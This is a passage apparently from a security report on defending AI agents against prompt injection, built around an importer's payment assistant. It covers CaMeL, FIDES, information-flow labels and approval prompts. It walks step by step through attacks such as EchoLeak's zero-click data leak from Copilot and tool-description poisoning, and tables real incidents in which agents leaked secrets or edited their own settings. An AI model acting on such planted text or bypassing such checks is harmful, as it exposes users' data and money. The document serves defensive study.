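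A simpler argument matters more in practice. Chang and colleagues' sentence about sending a completed report can be an attack or a legitimate command, depending on the user's task. A filter that sees only the sentence must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong once, however much computing power it has. Giving the filter the user's request solves that case, but it doesn't help when the answer depends on a fact that neither text contains, such as whether the supplier delivered 60 lamps.

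None of these arguments rules out a more reliable model. The Decoder notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and OpenAI has since reported large improvements with Astra. These statements are compatible because training can keep lowering the success rate of attacks without proving that it is zero. Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is secure.

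### Why a lower rate still matters

An imperfect filter may still be useful, just as imperfect locks and alarms still stop many burglars. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their results show that a determined attacker can get through, but not how many attackers would make the effort.

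A lower attack success rate helps more when each failed attempt takes the attacker more effort or carries more risk of exposure. At Claude Opus 5's rate of 0.2% for a single attempt, an attacker would need about 500 independent attempts on average for one success, compared with 200 for Opus 4.8. Sending 300 more emails takes little effort, although a firm might notice 500 strange emails from one sender. To retry with a poisoned tool description, the attacker must reword text that a client may have pinned and that every user's client downloads, so repeated attempts are more likely to expose the attacker.

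The importer also benefits if attackers move on to easier targets. This helps less against an attacker who wants this firm's money in particular, or who sends the same email to thousands of firms. If 1% of 10,000 firms fall for one email, the attacker gets 100 payments without adapting the attack.

The possible loss matters as much as the attacker's success rate. Suppose the payment service limits each payment to £2,500 and the attacker succeeds once in 500 attempts. The expected loss is at most £5 per attempt, which the firm may accept. But if one success lets the attacker copy the whole customer database, the firm can't undo the leak, and even the same 0.2% success rate may be too high.

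## Can a system keep untrusted text from deciding what an agent does?

Filters and training are meant to stop a model from obeying planted text. Other designs are built on the assumption that some planted text will get through, so the model that reads it can't choose what the agent does next. They rely instead on an ordinary program, which applies the same rules however persuasive the text is.

### CaMeL, step by step

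In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. One plans the task and can use tools, while the other reads untrusted text and has no access to tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds an interpreter, a program that carries out the plan and records where each piece of data came from.

Suppose the lamp importer's assistant used CaMeL, and the office manager asked it to pay Keller's latest invoice. The planning model reads the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request, but no email. It writes a short program:

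```
email   = find_email("Keller")
invoice = read(email, "account number and sum in euros")
pounds  = convert(invoice.sum, "EUR", "GBP")
pay(invoice.account, pounds)
```

The interpreter then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and records that an outsider wrote the body.
2. It gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can return only an account number and a sum.
3. It stores both values, with a record that they came from the email.
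4. It sends the sum to the converter, and records that the result depends on both the email and the converter company.
5. Before the payment, it checks the call against the firm's policy. Suppose this says that an account number from an outside email must match the bookkeeper's list. If the number matches, the payment goes through, and otherwise the interpreter blocks it.

An instruction in the email to search the customer database has no effect, because the program has no such step and the planning model never sees the instruction. But the reading model might follow a different instruction and return the attacker's account number, so the check in step 5 is still necessary.

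Planning before seeing any data is harder because the model has to write code that picks values out of a tool's output without knowing what that output looks like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that tool descriptions in two benchmarks had to fully describe each tool's output format before CaMeL performed reasonably well. The plans can also become long. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for plans on the AgentDojo benchmark.

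When a program fails, CaMeL shows the planning model the error message and lets it try again. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that this retry loop runs outside the checks of CaMeL's interpreter. Each new attempt starts with no record of untrusted data from the previous one, even though the error message may depend on that data.

### What the protection costs

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% in their original 2025 tests.

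Later tests found that CaMeL reduced task completion more than earlier tests had shown. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks with its policies on. It completed about twice as many with them off, but some attacks then succeeded. A newer system called Randori matched the higher figure, and attacks succeeded in only two of its 1,296 attacked runs. Both papers present a rival to CaMeL. The SecureClaw test also connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

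Other systems leave the agent's usual loop in place and restrict its tool calls. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), Progent writes a narrow set of permissions from the user's request and enforces them on every later call. It completed as many ordinary tasks as SecureClaw in the same test, but at least 20 attacks succeeded. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attacks succeeded against Progent, and it completed about 60% of banking tasks and 88% of office tasks under attack. That test used hand-written policies, which may explain the better result.

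### Six patterns and what each forbids

CaMeL uses one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern makes the agent less flexible. All six share the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

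| Pattern | What it forbids | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan then execute | Tool results can't add or change steps | Change the content of a step, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | The model reading each document has no tools and can return only a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
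| Dual LLM | The planner can't see outside text, and the reader can't use tools | Change the value the reader returns |
| Code then execute | Outside text can't change the program | Change the values the program passes on |
| Context minimization | The user's wording can't affect the final answer, because the application removes it first | Affect the steps before its removal |

For example, an agent might have to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and returns only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file onto the list of invoices, but could have done the same by writing a real invoice.

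### One invoice, label by label

Information-flow control, on which CaMeL's checks depend, means labelling data by source or sensitivity and enforcing rules on where it may go and what it may influence. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the method in detail for FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. If a value *z* depends on *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are, and

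readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

In words, only someone who may read both sources may read the result. The importer's payment to Keller could have these labels:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The office manager's request | Trusted | Staff |
| Email: sender and date | Trusted | Staff, Keller |
| Email: body, including the sum of 2,400 euros | Untrusted | Staff, Keller |
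| Exchange rate | Untrusted | Staff, the converter company |
| Sum in pounds | Untrusted | Staff |
| Keller's account number, from the bookkeeper's list | Trusted | Staff |

The sum in pounds depends on the email and the exchange rate. Keller isn't allowed to read one of these and the converter company isn't allowed to read the other, so only staff are allowed to read the result.

FIDES keeps the body of the email in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the contents to a tool without reading them, so its decisions remain trusted.

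The first outgoing call is to the converter, whose company isn't permitted to read Keller's invoice, so a strict confidentiality rule would block the conversion. FIDES can instead allow a tool to send data out if either the recipient is permitted to read it or the decision to send it was trusted. The planner hadn't seen the email's body when it chose to convert the sum, so the decision was trusted and the call goes ahead.

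The firm could set a policy that requires the decision to pay and the account number to come from trusted sources, but accepts an untrusted sum up to its £5,000 limit. The payment to Keller meets these conditions. If the planner had taken the account number from the email's body, the policy would have blocked the call.

### When every label says "untrusted"

If the planning model reads the email's body itself, everything it writes afterwards may depend on that text. Every later decision is therefore untrusted too, including a payment to a different supplier.

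The sets of readers shrink in a similar way. If the assistant summarizes letters from six suppliers, each addressed only to the firm, only staff may read the summary. The assistant then can't send Keller any part of the summary, even a sentence about Keller's own letter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for this problem, in which every piece of data ends up with the labels of everything else.

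Costa and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary AgentDojo tasks using GPT-4o:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovered much of the loss in three of the four settings. Travel was the exception because the policies already allowed many of its tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

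Some of the remaining failures were intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy prevents. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on what the agent found, so no plan made in advance could cover every case.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent without policies, 21 on FIDES without policies, and none on either agent with policies. However, they marked a field as untrusted if an attack in the benchmark used it, while a real developer has to decide without knowing the attacks. They also left out attacks that changed only the text of an answer.

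The policies control where data goes, but an observer can still learn something from which tools the agent uses. If the assistant calls the converter only for invoices in euros, the converter company can infer from each call that the importer has received one.

More precise labels could reduce the spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much each source contributed to an output, or removing a source and testing whether the agent's action changes. Both methods would produce only an estimate, so an attacker could try to write text that has more influence than estimated.

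### Controlled exceptions

A firm can also allow exceptions to the rules. Endorsement treats a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, and declassification lets someone see data they otherwise couldn't.

FIDES can limit how much information an exception lets through. Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to pay Keller if an invoice has arrived. The reading model is allowed to answer only yes or no, and the planner may act on that answer. An email can make the answer wrong, but it can't use a yes or no to give the planner a new instruction.

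However, a wrong answer may be all the attacker wants. When the office manager asks which of six invoices to pay first, the answer is one of six names, or about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6). That is far too little to carry an instruction, but a supplier who wants to be paid first only needs to change the answer to its own name.

A person can also grant the exception. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can ask the user to endorse a whole email. If a trusted colleague sends a list of ten jobs, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if a stranger has added an eleventh job and the user misses it, that job becomes trusted too. PRUDENTIA doesn't offer the same shortcut for declassification, because whether to release private information depends too much on the situation.

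Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons exaggerated the cost of these systems. Those tests gave a protected agent no credit for a task that needed a person's approval, while in effect allowing the unprotected agent unlimited approvals. They propose measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. With no approvals allowed and OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the results were:

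| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

This is the right comparison for a firm that would otherwise approve every consequential action. A firm willing to let an agent act alone without the protection would complete more tasks.

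### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven demonstrated attacks on commercial agents and tools, and asks which established security principle each one violated. According to its summary, all eleven violated secure information flow, usually because private data reached an attacker. Each also violated at least one other principle:

| Product or attack | What happened | Other principle violated |
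|---|---|---|
| Devin (exposed ports) | The agent made its entire file system available at a public web address | Least privilege |
| Devin (secrets) | The agent sent stored secrets to the attacker's server | Least privilege |
| Cursor | The agent leaked credentials after reading a planted ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | The agent sent out secret keys using `ping`, a network command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
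| AI ClickFix | The agent pasted a command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human error |
| Microsoft Copilot | The agent put private data in a link, which the user then clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| DeepSeek | The chatbot decoded a script, which then ran in the user's browser | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | The model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
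| ChatGPT memory | A planted memory sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The agent edited its own settings to permit the attacker's code | Tamper resistance |
| ChatGPT Operator | The agent copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human error |

Complete mediation means every request has to pass a security check. Tamper resistance means an attacker can't alter the components that enforce security. "Human error" here means the design failed to allow for people's mistakes. The paper's more detailed case studies classify the Cursor, ChatGPT memory and Operator attacks slightly differently.

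Information flow is too broad a principle to distinguish one attack from another, and the researchers applied all the principles in hindsight. The other principles are more useful because some of them suggest specific repairs. Amp's developers could prevent the agent from editing its settings file, and Claude Code could require approval for `ping`. Both are fixed rules, but rules for which ports Devin may open or which sites Operator may visit are harder to write because they depend on the user's task.

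### Keeping the model out of the trusted base

These repairs work only if the component that enforces them is reliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the operating system, the policy and the reference monitor (the program that checks each action) in the trusted computing base, and leaves the model out. However, Kolluri and colleagues list the planning model among the components that CaMeL and FIDES both trust. This model shouldn't read outside text unless the system permits it, but it can still misunderstand the office manager and write the wrong program.

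A second model used as the monitor would have the same weakness as the agent's model. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare such a monitor to memory protection that works only some of the time. If it refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can still search for the 1% it allows.

Some designs combine fixed and learned parts. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which creates a temporary agent for each task and gives it only the data it seems to need. A firewall uses fixed rules, which don't depend on a model, to check the format of messages to and from outside services. A learned component adjusts the policy for sharing data, so the decision about how much to share still depends on a model.

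Trinity, from Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, relies on a fixed program for every decision about permissions. The model can only propose an action from a finite list, and the program computes

σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny.

If a program allows or denies each of an agent's actions, is correct, and can't be bypassed, no text can make the agent carry out a denied action. Allowed actions can still cause harm. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful message.

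They also claim to prove that an attacker can always fool a model that relies only on training to tell commands from data. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, because a model that treated all text as data would never mistake data for a command, though it would be useless. Their practical recommendation, which doesn't depend on the proof, is that the software should record each text's origin in a tag outside the text, where an attacker can't write.

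*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also argues that making models more robust won't remove the need for system controls. It accepts that training and filters can stop many attacks, but notes that a request can have several meanings and that a small change in the input can change what a model does. A monitor checks the action itself, whatever led the model to propose it. The paper also responds to the objection that system controls can't contain very capable models, arguing that failures so far came from incomplete enforcement and don't show that containment is impossible.

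### From an intention to a rule

A monitor needs someone to write its policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists writing this policy as one of three open problems, along with separating instructions from data inside a model and tracking information as it passes through a model.

In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project saying that the work is done. The policy should let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by now it may have read text from strangers. Starting again with an empty context window would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

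Ideally, a program would translate the user's words *N* into a formal policy *P* such that, for every action *a* and every situation *s* the system can reach,

*N* permits *a* in *s* if and only if *P* permits *a* in *s*.

No program can directly check whether *P* matches *N*, because *N* is ambiguous. Researchers would have to define the terms in *N*, find a reliable way to compare it with *P*, and limit how much *P* can differ from *N* as the task changes. Existing translators typically use a language model to write *P* and don't verify the result.

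Suppose the importer's policy is "Don't share sensitive data." Whether data is sensitive depends on context. Keller's account number may be sensitive when a stranger asks for it, but Keller prints it on every invoice. A customer's name may be harmless in a delivery note but sensitive next to a comment about an unpaid debt. The firm can make the rule enforceable by listing the database fields that must never leave it. The monitor will enforce that list perfectly, but it won't block a private remark that an employee typed into an unlisted field.

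A policy also has to apply at a level where the software has enough information to judge an action. Browser agents often work through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, because these show what each click would do. Operating systems have a similar limitation. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentKernel* that a prompt injection inside a tool's result is well-formed data and violates none of the rules an operating system enforces on programs.

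Written policies have one advantage over training. If a firm narrows the set of permitted actions and the monitor works correctly, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked, whereas a retrained model may take actions it previously refused.

### False values in permitted calls

Even a correct policy can't ensure that the data an agent uses is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of an assistant that emails the user's schedule to his boss. Planted text in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another step, but it can change what the email says.

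CaMeL would likewise pay an inflated invoice from Keller. It would label the amount as untrusted, but the policy has to accept amounts from invoices. Requiring a trusted amount would block the payment until someone had checked the invoice against the firm's records.

Systems often don't check the agent's answers to the user. FIDES treats these answers as harmless by default and applies its policies only to tool calls, so a claim planted by a supplier could still reach the office manager.

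### Do these designs assume honest tool descriptions?

CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all keep untrusted text from deciding what an agent does, but Costa and colleagues include tool descriptions in the trusted configuration. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning, and they say that the three systems make the same assumptions about attackers.

Suppose the converter's description contains the planted sentence about the clearing account, with the attacker's account number. The attack on CaMeL would work like this:

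1. The planning model reads the description along with the office manager's request.
2. It writes the attacker's account number directly into the program.
3. The interpreter treats the number as trusted, because it came from the planner and not from an email.
4. A policy that checks only where the number came from allows the payment.

The bookkeeper's list would stop the payment if the policy checked every account number against it, including those the planner wrote. CaMeL's separation of planning from reading wouldn't help, because the planted text was in the material the planner is supposed to read.

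FIDES could represent this danger but not remove it. It gives each of the model's outputs the combined labels of the conversation and the tool definitions:

label(output) = label(conversation) ⊔ label(tool definitions),

where ⊔ means combining labels as in the invoice example. If the developer marked the converter's description as untrusted, every decision would be untrusted from the start, and the assistant couldn't pay anyone.

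The other designs offer different amounts of protection:

| Design | Does it assume honest descriptions? | Effect of a poisoned description |
|---|---|---|
| The six patterns | They address untrusted data and user prompts, not tool descriptions | It can change the plan, or the choice of action, before any restriction on data applies |
| AgentSandbox | No, an attacker may control a tool | The firewall can reject badly formed messages, but a well-formed one may pass |
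| Trinity | Not for blocking denied actions | It can still lead the model to propose a harmful action that the policy permits |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | No, it treats the model and most tool components as untrusted | A correct policy would block forbidden actions, but writing that policy is an open problem |

A system such as Progent may also be exposed if a model writes its permissions after reading a poisoned tool description, because the description could influence those permissions as well as the agent.

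The developer can avoid much of this by writing their own tool descriptions, as the importer could for its converter. If that isn't practical, the developer can put the outside tool in a separate agent that has no access to payments and can return only a number. The main planner then reads the developer's short description of that agent, and only a model that can't spend the firm's money reads the converter company's text.

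## Do approval prompts, logging and patching work as they do for other software?

Firms protect ordinary software in day-to-day use by asking people to confirm risky actions, keeping logs, installing patches and paying testers to look for weaknesses. They can do all of this for an agent too, but much of it works less well when the agent acts because of a sentence that a stranger wrote.

### How often do people approve?

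Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But some 62% of users have also, at some point, used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

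In one experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But an attack such as a diverted payment may be harder to notice, because it looks far more ordinary than these commands did.

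Anthropic now uses a classifier in place of most approval prompts, and it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. These figures come from Anthropic's own post promoting its product, and inattentive testers are easy to outperform. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also ran 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models using the classifier, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test shows little about how much the classifier adds. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review, which gives a better idea of what automated review can do.

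Four days after Anthropic's post, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, repeated its advice that a person should review and approve agents' actions. The two positions are compatible if people review only a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Directorate wrote with five other agencies, recommends approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. It also says that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

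### What would the approver need to know?

Anthropic improved its classifier mainly by giving it more context about each command. For example, the classifier now checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or a private repository, because the same command can be routine in one case and a leak in the other. A person approving the command also needs to know which kind of repository it is, and the command itself may not include that information.

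Suppose the lamp importer's payment tool asks the office manager to confirm each payment, and shows her the supplier's name, the account number and the amount. She is unlikely to remember Keller's account number, so she probably won't notice a wrong one. To judge the payment, she needs to know which number the firm has on file and where the new one came from.

A better prompt would show the office manager that this account differs from the one on file and that the account number came from an outside email that arrived today. An ordinary program has to write this message from the firm's records, because a hijacked model could write a falsely reassuring one. If the account number matches the bookkeeper's list and the payment is within the limit, the tool can skip the prompt. The office manager might then see one prompt a month instead of 20 a day, and have time to phone Keller.

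Even a good approval prompt can't help her with facts she has no way to check. If Keller bills for 60 lamps and the warehouse hasn't counted them, she would be approving the bill without knowing whether 60 lamps arrived.

### Why a hijacked agent's logs look normal

Someone who breaks into a company's network often leaves traces, such as failed password attempts or a login from an unfamiliar machine, but an attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to log in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker who takes over one of a procurement agent's minor tools, then uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted agent performed every action, the audit logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect.

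If the importer's assistant paid the wrong account, an investigator would find the following:

| Record | What it contains | Does it reveal the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's log | A valid login, the account number and the sum | No |
| Payment tool's log | The call and its arguments | It shows the wrong number, but not its source |
| Mail server's log | The sender and time of each email | Only if the investigator already suspects an email |
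| The model's full input and output | The request, tool descriptions, emails, calls and results | Usually |
| Saved versions of tool descriptions | Each text the converter company supplied, with dates | Yes, if a changed description caused the payment |

David C of the NCSC advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's input and output and its use of tools and other services. He also recommends responding to failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. Responding to failed calls helps less against an attacker who has practised on a copy of the model, because those failures happen on the attacker's own machine.

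Full logs would contain the importer's emails and customer records, which would make them worth stealing. The agencies also warn that long reasoning and repeated context make logs large and hard to search. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the logs. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent has permission to do both.

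Investigators can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by replaying the input. An agent may act differently each time, even on what looks like the same prompt, so an investigator can replay the saved input many times in a test environment, with and without the suspicious email, and compare how often the agent makes the wrong payment.

A firm that uses another company's agent may not have these records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden text in an email made the agent search the user's inbox for sensitive data and send it to an attacker's web address. The request came from the service's own machines, so it might not appear in the user's browser history or in the employer's monitoring of its computers. The flaw was fixed by September 2025, but a customer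 would have had to rely on the vendor to learn whether anyone had exploited it.

### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak was a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account. The attack worked like this:

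1. The attacker emails an employee. The email reads like a request to the employee and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's prompt injection classifier doesn't flag it.
2. The attacker repeats the request under headings on many common topics, such as staff leave, to make it likely that Copilot's search will retrieve some part of the email.
3. The employee later asks Copilot about one of those topics, and Copilot puts the planted text into the context window with the company's own information.
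4. The model follows the planted text. It takes the most sensitive information it can find in the context window and writes it into the web address of an image.
5. Copilot normally removes outside links and images from its answers, but its filter misses a less common way of writing them.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. It may load images only from approved sites, so the attacker has routed the address through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.
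7. The Teams service requests the attacker's address, and the stolen information arrives in the attacker's server log.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. The planted text also asked the reader not to refer to the email, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it as a source. As far as Ravia knows, no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack.

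*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed its fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the researchers' tests.

### Did the fix remove the injection?

Two of the failures in EchoLeak were ordinary bugs that Microsoft could patch. It could make the filter recognize every way of writing a link and stop the Teams service from fetching outside addresses at anyone's request. Both repairs are fixed rules that work however the attacker words the email. The classifier's failure has no comparable repair, because the email looked like normal business mail.

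Microsoft's public record of the flaw doesn't describe the fix. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now removes the less common links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Neither change enables the model to recognize a planted instruction. The first makes it harder for data to leave. The second can keep planted text away from the model, but Copilot may then miss emails the employee needs.

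An earlier leak from Copilot suggests why blocking one route for data to leave isn't enough. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack reported in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. By January 2025, Aim's researchers had EchoLeak working, which also began with an email but needed no click. Amazon dealt with a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links, which also blocks one route but leaves the injection possible. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

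Closing these routes is still worthwhile, because no wording can make an application leak data through an outside image if it never loads one. But an agent with tools has many other ways to send data out, and planted text can also change an answer without sending any data. Aim's Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the long-term fix would require fundamentally redesigning how developers build agents.

### How the catalogues classify prompt injection

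Security teams track flaws with two public catalogues. CVE lists specific flaws in specific products, each with its own number, and CWE classifies the kinds of weakness behind them. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711.

MITRE has had a CWE entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, since November 2024. It is classified under command injection, the family that includes flaws in how programs build shell commands. According to the entry's notes, a different classification may fit when a developer builds prompts from untrustworthy third-party sources, as may happen with indirect prompt injection. The most important attacks on agents therefore have no clear place in the catalogue.

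The entry also rates removing misleading or dangerous characters from input as highly effective. That could be true in its example, a chatbot that explains the difference between two weaknesses. The repaired version accepts only "CWE-" followed by digits, and an attacker can't fit an instruction into that format. The importer can use the same kind of rule for a currency code, but not for the body of an email, where deceptive text can consist of ordinary characters.

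Microsoft labelled EchoLeak's CVE record CWE-74, the broader category of injection, rather than CWE-1427 (GCVE, 2025). *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from the vulnerability database GCVE, counts 19 CVE records that cite CWE-1427. That count leaves out EchoLeak and any other flaw with a different label.

EchoLeak's severity scores also differ, at 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Much of the gap comes from the criterion for whether the damage extends beyond the security boundary of the flawed component, which is marked yes in Microsoft's score and no in the database's. Either answer is defensible for an assistant whose purpose is to read the rest of the company's data.

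### When does a vendor call it a vulnerability?

Microsoft can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, and it did so for EchoLeak even though customers had nothing to patch. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools received a CVE number in August 2026 for a prompt injection that bypassed the approval step protecting its shell tool. Both reports concerned a particular product and a safeguard that the vendor had meant to work.

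Vendors have been less willing to accept reports about text that a product passes to the model by design. Shaikh and Montaruli found this when they reported tool poisoning. Microsoft, for example, rejected their report about its AutoGen framework.

Microsoft's two answers can be consistent, because anyone can email a Copilot user, whereas an AutoGen developer chooses which servers to connect. But the difference affects firms that scan their installed software against the CVE list. The scanner can warn them about an old version of Amazon's tools, but it won't warn them that their agent framework passes every tool description to the model unchecked, because that behaviour has no CVE number and no patch would remove it.

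### Testing for the wrong outcome

In a penetration test, a firm pays people to attack its systems and report what they achieved. Testers usually count an attack as successful if it gives them control over something they shouldn't control, such as a server, a password or a database. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf argue that this test of success isn't enough for systems that act on a model's output.

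*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material the assistant retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst sees it. The paper would count this as a successful penetration, even though the attacker stole no password and changed no database, because an attacker with stated abilities made the AI violate one of the system's operational objectives.

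Applied to the importer, their method might look like this:

1. The firm writes down its objectives, such as paying suppliers only what it owes them.
2. The testers list what the model influences, including payment arguments and advice about which invoice to pay first.
3. They list who can reach the model with text, such as anyone who sends an email, and the converter company.
4. Before testing, they define failure. For example, a planted passage must not change which invoice the assistant recommends paying first.
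5. They run each attack many times, because the model's behaviour varies.
6. They report the attack, the conditions, how often it worked and what it would have cost.

An ordinary test might miss the planted passage in step 4, because the assistant makes its recommendation without any forbidden access. Unlike an ordinary test report, the report for this test gives a success rate. If an attack fails in all 300 runs, its true success rate is probably below about 1%, but a differently worded attack might succeed more often. In its entry, MITRE advises developers to repeat tests whenever they change the model or its weights. A firm using a hosted model therefore needs to know when the vendor updates it.

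The definition is broad, though Allahbakhsh and colleagues exclude model errors that no attacker caused. If Keller inflates an invoice and the assistant pays it, the test counts this as a successful attack, because an attacker has made the AI violate the firm's objective. The METAPI benchmark leaves that case out. The broader definition is more useful to the importer, which loses the money either way. But the fix is to check the warehouse's receipt, since retraining the model wouldn't help.

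### How much of the official guidance is new?

Much of the recent advice applies established controls to agents. On 1 May 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance that advises organizations to handle AI security within their existing security programmes. Its appendix lists the controls they should have in place before deploying an agent, including strong authentication, least privilege, short-lived credentials and checks on suppliers.

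| Advice for agents in the joint guidance | Older equivalent | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identity and few permissions | Separate accounts and least privilege for programs | Little |
| Check permission on every call | Complete mediation | Little |
| Use only approved tools and versions | Lists of approved software | The approval also has to cover the description |
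| Require approval for high-impact actions | A second signature on large payments | The approver needs to know where each value came from |
| Log tool calls, prompts and decisions | Audit logs | The log has to include what the model read |
| Filter inputs for prompt injection | Filters for known web attacks | The filter has to judge meaning |
| Arrange instructions in a clear hierarchy | None | It works only if the model follows the hierarchy |
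| Avoid persuasive language in tool descriptions | None | An outside company may ignore the advice |

The older standards fit EchoLeak surprisingly well. Reddy and Gujral match its steps to entries on least privilege, information flow, network boundaries and audit records in NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. They also match the first step to input validation, but this is the weakest fit because nothing about the email was invalid. David C links his advice on staff awareness, secure design, making attacks harder and monitoring to ETSI TS 104 223, a European baseline for AI security.

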